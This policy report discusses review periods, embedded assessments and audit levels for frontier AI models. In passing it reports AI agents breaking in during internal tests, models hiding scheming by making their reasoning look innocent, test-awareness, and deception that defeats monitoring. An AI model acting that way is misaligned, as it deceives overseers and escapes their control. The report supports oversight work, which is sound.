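The European guide of 20 business days and the full American period of 30 calendar days are almost the same length. Without public holidays, 20 business days span about 28 calendar days, and 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. A government team that used the full American period would therefore meet the European guide, unless public holidays left it with fewer than 20 business days.

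But the European figure is a suggested minimum, and the American one is a maximum. A developer that offered an evaluator three working days would be well within the American limit, but it would fall 17 days short of the European example and need to justify the difference. The scope differs too. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the American framework concerns cyber capabilities. The European code also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Evaluators would struggle to test for all of these in a single 20-day period without separate teams.

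According to BGR, a May 2026 draft of the American order allowed up to 90 days for review, three times the final limit, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump was due to sign the draft that month but called off the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the draft as nearly identical to the June order. That may be true of most of the text, but the review period changed.

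The public case for less time was mainly about competition. On 21 May, after cancelling the signing, Trump said he didn't want to get "in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Officials on the other side worried that advanced models could greatly accelerate cyberattacks. Mondaq's analysis presents 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions. As reported, neither side based its preferred figure on how long a cyber evaluation takes.

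Short reviews have advantages. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases. A long period of government-only access also keeps the model from the trusted partners who are supposed to use it for defence. If a rival developer or a foreign government already has a similar model, those partners lose time that attackers may be using.

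Past evaluations suggest that testers need more than 14 days. Fourteen days include ten weekdays, which is enough for automated tests and perhaps some manual probing. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays, including a fix and a second round of testing. The AI Security Institute's three tiers of testing took about a month at the shortest, so a 30-day limit leaves little room for a faulty checkpoint or a late fix. The government can ease the time pressure by deciding earlier whether a model is covered, since the order allows developers to ask during development.

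Ninety days would have contained 64 or 65 weekdays, enough for several rounds of fixes and new tests. However, the draft's figure was also only an upper limit, so it would not have guaranteed the government any extra time. A longer limit might even have reduced participation, because a company that would accept 30 days could refuse 90. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that several questions were still open in late July, including what the exact review process would be and whether the framework was truly voluntary. These two questions matter more than the choice between 30 and 90 days, because they determine whether the government gets any time to test.

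## Should outside review begin before a release candidate exists?

Most current rules and agreements tie outside review to a model's launch, but a model can do harm long before then, as the break-ins during internal tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but the figure of 80 is California's claim in the lawsuit.

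Outside review that begins only once a release candidate exists is too late to prevent such an incident, and it may never begin if a company keeps the model for its own use.

### The case for starting earlier

Developers increasingly use their best models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. The danger from this internal use depends on the company's practices as well as on the model. Suppose two companies each give the same model 10,000 tasks a day, and it attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000. Both companies have a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful attempts in the tasks it covers. At the first company the monitor covers 99% of tasks, so about one attempt goes unnoticed every five days. At the second it covers half the tasks, so about three go unnoticed every five days. An evaluator who tested the model through an API would get the same result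 for both companies.

Late findings are also harder to act on. A developer that learns a week before launch that a safeguard fails can try to repair it, but if training rewarded the model for cheating, the developer might have to repeat part of the training. By then its staff may have used the model for weeks, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, and the model may already have helped build its successor.

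Some evidence is easiest to see during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view as the model learns to make its reasoning sound innocent. An evaluator who saw only the final version might find nothing. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An outsider with only the last checkpoint could have measured the higher rate, but not traced the increase to that stage.

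Developers may not want to show outsiders their training records. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer could read the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders could, but says that evaluators can pool specialist knowledge of scheming and apply it at several companies. Pooling would work only if such reviews became normal practice, because a group that reviews one cooperative developer once can't spread the effort of building that knowledge across several companies.

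### Why early results may not carry over

The main objection is that an early checkpoint differs from the released model. A test of o3 at the start of that training stage would have been badly out of date by the end. Developers often add or revise the safeguards for customers late in development, so early tests also give little idea of how well the released model will resist jailbreaks. Outside reviewers may also raise concerns about a fault the developer was about to fix anyway.

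This objection is stronger against reassuring results than against worrying ones. If an early checkpoint can help someone make a pathogen, the developer has time to find out whether the ability persists and to prepare safeguards. But the developer can't rely at launch on an early finding that the checkpoint cannot help, because the next stage of training may change that. The objection also matters little for internal deployment. Once staff are using a checkpoint, its risks matter whatever the company later releases.

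Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing more than once. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever the risk is likely to have risen enough to matter. An evaluator might test again when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outsiders release new software that makes the model more capable. This avoids testing every checkpoint, but evaluators won't know about internal benchmark results unless someone at the company tells them.

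### What an embedded assessment involves

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September 2026. Jacob Charnock led both this paper and the work on access levels. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that assessments cover at least how the developer monitors AI agents inside the company, how it limits what those agents can reach, and how well its models are aligned.

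| Design choice | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, where continuous review is not yet possible | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Rights of access, security, independence and legal protection | The same access as employees who do comparable work |
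| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A fixed evaluation period is easy to plan, but the developer and the evaluators have to agree on it before the evaluators understand the systems they will examine. A strict end date also discourages evaluators from investigating unexpected results. Under a flexible arrangement, they continue until they have finished an agreed set of tests or have enough evidence to answer the agreed questions. The two sides may then disagree about how much evidence is enough.

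Continuous review lets evaluators see changes as they happen and check whether fixes last. American regulators already do this in some industries, keeping at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks. Resident inspection is therefore practicable, but these inspectors have legal powers that a private AI evaluator lacks. GovAI's researchers recommend continuous review mainly because AI companies change their models, permissions and monitoring so fast that a three-week review is soon out of date. However, the pilots they drew on were too short to show what a permanent team would find.

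Developers who choose when a review takes place can invite outsiders when they expect good results. Regular reviews prevent this but give developers time to tidy up beforehand. Unannounced visits would show ordinary practice more accurately, but developers may struggle to arrange vetting, supervision and interviews at short notice.

The terms cover how the developer handles unexpected requests from an evaluator. GovAI's researchers want the developer to grant them unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. They also suggest a safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. In return, evaluators could use company laptops, leave their notes on site and accept a waiting period before joining a competitor. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's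 AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With a strict waiting period, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information before publication, but could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a response listing the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting others. A quarterly report would also match California's default timetable, under which large developers send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

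Evaluators would first report serious findings to a named person, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person did not deal with them, the evaluators could turn to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The GovAI researchers would in future add a government body for the worst cases, but they admit that developers may be less willing to take part if evaluators can report them to the authorities. Even with this addition, evaluators could not stop the work themselves.

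### The first assessments inside developers

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic, and has since done further work at OpenAI with Redwood Research.

| Company and subject | Dates in 2026 | Outside staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monitoring of its internal agents | March | One from METR | Three weeks |
| OpenAI, monitoring of its internal agents | 21 July to 11 August | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | 16 weekdays |
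| OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack | July and August | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days on site |

The two OpenAI exercises appear to have been separate, because they had different subjects and different numbers of staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* covers only the Hugging Face inquiry, since METR and Redwood did not announce the monitoring review until October.

Both reviews of monitoring found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had since repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. These quick responses support early review, because the companies could repair systems already in use without waiting for the next launch. But in three weeks at Anthropic, METR had time to examine only some of the aspects of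 monitoring that GovAI's researchers recommend. It did not cover how quickly staff review an alarm, for example.

The Hugging Face inquiry was harder. The researchers could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and a huge number of messages between agents to examine. At 20 minutes each, reading the transcripts alone would take about 433 hours. Three people working six 8-hour days have 144 hours. They may have done some of the reading elsewhere, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details.

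OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the researchers could resolve open questions. The inquiry therefore worked a little like a flexible assessment, except that the researchers needed OpenAI's consent for each extension.

Readers have seen only part of what the evaluators found. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was removed. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future. Under the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, though the published report explained how much the redactions mattered.

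### From pledges to programmes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get such access.

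On 22 September, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
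| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards); a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

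Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks, more than 30 times the length of METR's pilot at Anthropic. They will test four claims about whether training gave the model a reason to undermine its developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether the model attempts it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempts.

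Apollo's terms limit what it can learn from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to statements quoted by thezvi.

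METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal for assessing alignment. The proposal, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes analysing a company's internal incidents and asking whether training may hide evidence of worse misbehaviour. A single training run may not be enough to answer that question.

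Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. By then, OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees.

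OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics have the stronger case on the term "employee-like", since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. But the programme goes well beyond an API test, and OpenAI has not presented it as the final stage. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord requires independent audits but not employee-like access, so OpenAI could comply with it and still fall short of Altman's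 pledge.

### The risk to independence

An evaluator who works in a developer's office for months may come to see the developer's problems as its staff do, and may hope for another contract or a job. Remote evaluators face pressure too. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But an evaluator inside the company also depends on it for a desk, a laptop and access to staff.

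The AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions in its open letter of 18 September 2026:

- Evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no significant other business with the developer or payment that depends on their findings.
- Developers should host several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
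- Developers should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customers' data.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators stand to gain from better access, but the conditions, particularly the first, would also bind them.

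OpenAI's programme meets some of the conditions. It has four assessors, and its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The approved staff lists don't meet the condition on access.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still help OpenAI make safer models, but its findings deserve less weight than those of an organisation with no such history.

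METR took part in all three of the first assessments and is part of both companies' new programmes. Its experience makes it an obvious choice, but a mistake in its methods could now affect the outside review of two of the largest developers. The Forum's condition about involving several organisations would help only if some of them examined the same question, because assessors working on separate subjects can't correct each other's mistakes.

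*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers rotating evaluators, as regulators do with nuclear inspectors. Rotation reduces the risk that evaluators grow too close to the staff, but each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings. The paper also suggests waiting periods like the one-year rule that bars some senior American bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank they have just supervised.

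### Does embedding replace a fixed period before release?

An embedded team could shorten the final round of tests, because it would already have a contract and working accounts and could try out its tasks on earlier checkpoints. In the illustrative 18-day evaluation of one dangerous behaviour, this would remove the one day set aside for terms and access and perhaps two of the four days for adapting tasks. The other 15 working days would remain, because the main runs, reruns, writing and factual checks all depend on the release candidate.

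Teams embedded in a developer may also study different risks from those that matter most at launch. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so SecureBio's biologists still have reason to test what a customer could learn about pathogens. GovAI's researchers consider tests of the final checkpoint important, but leave them out of their proposal because an API is usually enough to run them. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants embedding to complement other outside oversight.

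The timetables for assessments and releases also don't match. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the assessments could not inform that launch. Quarterly reports would have a similar problem, because a report on one model could easily come out after its successor.

Embedding evaluators could even make it harder to staff a proper test before release. The GovAI researchers warn that evaluation organizations may have to move people from pre-deployment work to embedded teams, at least until the field grows. If a developer hosted six evaluators for four months and then gave others three days with the release candidate, the product would be poorly tested even though its training process had been studied well.

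An embedded team also has no more control over the launch date than a remote team, although it may be able to report a serious flaw to the board within hours.

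## How should review time, access and data be allotted?

Another week of review is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its drawbacks. The benefit depends on how likely the model is to have a serious flaw, how likely evaluators are to find it that week, whether the developer then fixes it, and how much damage it would otherwise do. But the developer loses revenue, users wait longer for the model's benefits, staff on both sides spend more time on the review, and secrets could leak over a longer period. The evaluators also can't test another company's model that week.

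The table uses invented figures. The model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that earlier weeks missed. The developer fixes whatever evaluators find, and a week of review costs $10 million in total.

| Week | Chance of finding the flaw that week | Harm avoided if the flaw would cost $1 billion | Harm avoided if it would cost $10 billion |
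|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $50 million | $500 million |
| 2 | 2.5% | $25 million | $250 million |
| 3 | 1.25% | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| 4 | 0.63% | $6.3 million | $63 million |
| 5 | 0.31% | $3.1 million | $31 million |
| 6 | 0.16% | $1.6 million | $16 million |
| 7 | 0.08% | $0.8 million | $8 million |

Three weeks of review are worth their cost when $1 billion in damage is at stake, and six weeks are when $10 billion is, so ten times the damage justifies only twice the testing. If the developer fixed just one flaw in five, even the first week would barely be worth its cost with $1 billion at stake. A firm commitment to act on findings can therefore be worth more than extra days of review.

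Real evaluations do not follow such a smooth curve. If evaluators must invent a new test, as Apollo Research expected to do for Claude Opus 4.6, they may find nothing in the first two weeks and a great deal in the third. A two-week review would then cost money without providing assurance.

A developer that sets the length of a review alone will tend to end it too early, because the developer bears most of the losses from a delay while the public bears much of the harm from a missed flaw. Evaluators have the opposite bias, because a missed flaw damages their reputation and a late launch doesn't hurt them.

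### Flexible periods or a fixed minimum?

Developers favour flexibility partly because they release models in small steps and learn from how people use them. If every step required a full review, they might save up changes for fewer, larger releases, which would be harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum also points to the cost of repeating tests and the shortage of qualified outside assessors. Its members want outside assessments at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

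OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 plan for a federal law, also proposes a deadline. Khan (2026) reproduces the plan's main provisions in a commentary with the same title. US CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a period set by law. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so an understaffed agency could not delay a release indefinitely.

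Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Evaluators want a minimum review period because the developer has most of the bargaining power. Without a minimum, the period can shrink to three working days, as UK AISI's did for Claude Opus 4.6. A known minimum also lets evaluators book specialists and computing power in advance.

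The two positions are closer than they look. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, as calling for at least 20 business days when the system is "substantially novel". The standard does not ask for that much time for every minor update. It is harder to settle who decides whether an update is minor.

### Four levels of assurance

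*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, links an audit's time and access to how much confidence readers can have in its result. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access given at the level before.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, filters on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
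| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, records of computing use, any relevant employee or process | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
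| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. According to the paper, those two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

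The European example of twenty business days is near the short end of AAL-1, so even a developer that followed it fully would give readers only limited assurance. AAL-2 takes months, so it won't fit between a release candidate and a launch unless the auditors are already working inside the company.

Despite their similar names, these levels do not match access levels AL1 to AL3. For example, AAL-1 auditors receive the raw scores used to calculate log-probabilities, while evaluators with AL1 access do not get log-probabilities.

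### The proposals compared

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors to the American executive order. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work. These centres would not depend on fees from the developers they assess. The Federation acknowledges that another assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have staff, secure buildings and government contracts. Under a 30-day limit, though, any days spent passing work between a centre and an agency would reduce the testing time unless the two worked in parallel.

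| Question | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Federation of American Scientists | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Independent auditors | Federal agencies and federally funded research centres | Outsiders chosen by the developer, where appropriate | US CAISI |
| What sets the depth? | The assurance that stakeholders need | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Distance from danger thresholds, type of release and specific risks | A requirement limited to the most capable models |
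| How long? | From weeks at AAL-1 to continuous review at AAL-4 | Up to 30 days, as in the present order | No fixed period | A deadline set by law |
| Who decides on release? | Auditors control only their conclusions | The developer, as in the present order | The developer | The developer |
| What if the reviewer can't finish? | The report states its limits, and auditors draw adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals of access | The order still allows release | The developer decides | The developer can release without penalty |

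None of the four guarantees a minimum number of days before release, but they can be combined. The Forum's idea of adjusting reviews to the risk could determine how deep each review goes, AEF-1 could supply a minimum for novel systems, and the auditing paper's treatment of refused access could discourage developers from withholding data.

### What should set the length?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists high-risk capabilities, planned increases in model size and whether a release is reversible as factors in timing. Reversibility is especially important because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A model with downloadable weights may therefore need a full review even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

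Giving every release the same review period would prevent arguments about how to classify releases, but it would take up more of evaluators' scarce time. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released one major model and 11 minor updates a year, reviewing all 60 releases for 20 business days each would take 1,200 team-days per subject, or almost five full-time teams. Giving the minor updates five days each would reduce the total to 375 team-days, or one and a half teams.

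Review time should also depend on how new the test is. A familiar set of biology questions may need only a few days, while a new test for scheming could take more than 20 days, even if the model has changed little.

The length of a review should depend on what the evaluator's first tests show rather than on the developer's own benchmark scores, because checking those scores is part of the evaluator's job. The AI Security Institute starts with a few days of automated tests and tests further if they show a marked change. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. For example, if the danger threshold is 50% and the margin of error is four points, a score of 47% needs more testing, while a score of 20% probably does not.

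### Which data should go to whom?

The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar principles, including access that expires and permissions limited to what each person needs, both of which reduce the damage from a leak.

However, evaluators who see only what their planned tests require may test the wrong thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a well-behaved flagship product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere. A list of the company's other model versions and what each is allowed to do would help evaluators notice the problem, and it would reveal much less than the models' weights would.

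The table suggests how a developer could divide the material.

| Recipient | Material | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| All the evaluator's staff on the project | Release candidate, settings, test transcripts, list of other versions | Personal logins that expire after the review |
| Named specialists | Helpful-only model, hazardous transcripts, model internals if the test needs them | Vetting and a secure or supervised workspace |
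| Developer's board | The evaluator's full report | Confidentiality |
| Regulator, where one has authority | The full report and the developer's unredacted safety report | Confidential filing |
| Public | Scope, dates, limits on access, conclusions and assurance level | A statement by the evaluator that the summary is fair |

Unless the regulator has an unredacted copy, a developer can remove almost anything by calling it a trade secret. Khan recommends filing that copy confidentially and having someone rule on disputed redactions. In a country without such a regulator, the developer and the evaluator could name an arbitrator in their contract.

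### What should start and stop the clock?

The review period should start when the evaluator can run tests on the release candidate and has everything on a list agreed beforehand. The list might include the system prompt, tools, sampling settings, safeguards, past test results and the name of someone who can answer questions. If the period started when the contract was signed, login problems could use up testing time.

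Developers could reasonably object that an evaluator might keep finding something missing. A closed list reduces this risk, and the evaluator could have two business days to report a gap. After that, new requests would pause the review period only if both sides agreed or an arbitrator found the requests essential.

If the developer is late with something on the list, evaluators should get an extra day for each day of work they lose. The same could apply to questions still unanswered after three business days, which is how long OpenAI took to answer METR's most urgent questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. No extension is needed if evaluators can do other useful work while they wait.

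Each pause in the review should extend the deadline, as it does in European merger reviews. The contract should therefore set the earliest release date as the next business day after the review ends, and count early access for selected customers as a release.

### A calendar for a minor update

In this illustration, a developer makes a cheaper version of a model that has already had a full review. The safeguards stay the same.

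| Business day | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The developer sends a list of changes and its own test results, and the evaluator prepares the tests from the last full review |
| 1 | The evaluator checks its access and starts automated tests |
| 2 and 3 | The evaluator repeats any tests with results near a threshold and reads a sample of transcripts |
| 4 | The evaluator compares the results with the last full review and writes a short report |
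| 5 | The developer comments once and the evaluator corrects factual errors |
| 6 | The developer releases the update, or the review continues |

The two sides should agree beforehand on how large a change would extend the review to 20 days. The first five days would count towards the 20, so starting with the short review would not delay a model that turned out to need the longer one.

Evaluators won't find a rare new behaviour in five days. The calendar assumes that the older model's full review still applies to most of the new version. That is reasonable if the developer has only made the model cheaper to run, but less so if it has trained the model on new tasks.

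### A calendar for a large jump in capability

In the second illustration, a new model is much better at hacking. The evaluator follows the illustrative 18-day schedule for testing one dangerous behaviour and keeps two more days in reserve. The developer replaces the checkpoint on the morning of day 15, when the report is half written.

| Response | Earliest release | Delay | What the results cover |
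|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the full review | Day 35 | 14 business days | The new checkpoint |
| Retest what changed | Day 27 | 6 business days | The new checkpoint, with full tests where needed and small samples elsewhere |
| Release with a stated limitation | Day 21 | None | The old checkpoint |

Restarting the review gives the clearest result. Evaluators could probably save a few of the 20 days because they already have accounts and suitable tests. But always requiring a restart would discourage late fixes.

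For the retest, the evaluator spends day 15 checking the new version and reading the developer's list of changes. On days 16 and 17 it runs a small sample of every test. On days 18 to 21 it fully reruns the tests in the areas on the developer's list and in any others where the sample results look different. Writing then takes two days and the factual check takes three, so the review ends on day 26.

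The small samples matter because evaluators can't assume they know what changed. Training a model to refuse hacking requests might also alter its behavior in long agent tasks. If the new checkpoint misbehaves in 5% of runs, a sample of 60 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At a rate of 1%, the chance is only about 45%.

The restart costs $16 million more than the retest, based on the trade-off table, because it takes eight more business days. For a flaw that would cause $1 billion in damage, the restart is worth the extra cost only if it raises the chance of catching and fixing such a flaw by more than 1.6 percentage points. If the damage would be $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.16 points.

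The retest is a sensible default when the developer has changed a filter or fixed a bug. A restart makes more sense after substantial further training, or when the samples show unexpected differences. A restart also makes sense after a small change if the model's weights will be downloadable, because the stakes are higher.

If the developer releases on day 21 with a stated limitation, readers learn that the tests covered an earlier version, but the statement does not make the new version safer. Developers should use this option only for minor changes to models they can withdraw, and preferably limit access to selected customers until the evaluator finishes the retest. After the launch, evaluators should check that customers are using the tested version. At AAL-2, auditors do this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models.

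### A serious finding near the end

Serious findings often come late, because evaluators usually run automated tests before they try difficult attacks by hand. If an evaluator finds a new jailbreak on day 19, it should send the developer the transcripts and settings as soon as it can reproduce the problem, without waiting for the final report. The developer could then have three business days to say whether it can also reproduce the jailbreak, and should not release the model before replying.

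Developers may fear that an evaluator will hold up a launch with one weak warning after another. The contract can limit holds to findings that would be severe if true, and require evidence for each finding. If delay costs $10 million a week, a three-day wait costs about $6 million. A warning with a 1% chance of being right about a flaw that could cause $1 billion in damage represents an expected loss of $10 million, so the wait is worthwhile if the developer would fix the flaw.

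If the developer confirms the finding, it needs time to fix the problem, and the evaluator needs time to test the fix. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra included both the fix and the retest within 15 weekdays. If the two sides disagree, the final report should include the evaluator's finding and the developer's response. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of record so that companies can correct mistakes without controlling the conclusions.

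### What should the public learn about the review?

Besides dates and staffing, the published account should include a short log of when the review started, who caused each pause, when the checkpoint changed and how long the developer took to answer serious findings. Readers could then tell whether a 20-day review involved 20 days of testing or mostly waiting. Publishing the log on the day of release would avoid revealing the developer's launch plans to competitors.

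The account should also give the reason for each gap in the testing. For example, "not tested because the developer refused access" gives readers a different warning from "not tested because no reliable method exists".

Evaluators also need to specify when their results stop applying. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each conclusion name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and lapse after a material change. There is no agreed definition of a material change, so for now evaluators would have to define it in each report.

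### Who decides when there is no conclusion?

The right response to an inconclusive review depends on why the evaluator could not reach a conclusion.

| Reason | Would more time help? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld data or access | Yes, once the evaluator gets it | Pause the clock, and assume the worst on that point if the refusal continues without good reason |
| The evaluator ran out of staff or computing power | Usually | Allow one extension of ten business days or bring in a second evaluator |
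| No reliable test exists | Probably not soon | Release only with safeguards that would be adequate if the model had the ability in question |

The ten-day extension is illustrative. An extension helps with a temporary shortage but can't make up for a permanent one. Suppose an agency needs six weeks for each model, can test only one at a time and receives a new one every four weeks. It finishes the first review six weeks after receiving the model, the second after eight weeks and the third after ten. With a four-week deadline and a two-week extension, it would complete only the first on time. To keep up, the agency would need more staff, fewer models or lighter reviews.

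Khan writes that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for US CAISI. She expects experts and secure computing facilities to be harder to obtain than ordinary computing power, so the money may not remove the bottleneck quickly.

When a review is inconclusive, the developer usually decides whether to release the model. It knows the model best but also has the most to gain from launching it. Giving a private evaluator a veto would create a different problem, because the evaluator is unelected and has little reason to consider the benefits of a release.

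A government body has a better claim to that power. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail testing, according to Khan. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* favours mandatory vetting by US CAISI or private verification organisations, but not a standing government veto. OpenAI repeated in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, but its June plan leaves the release decision with developers.

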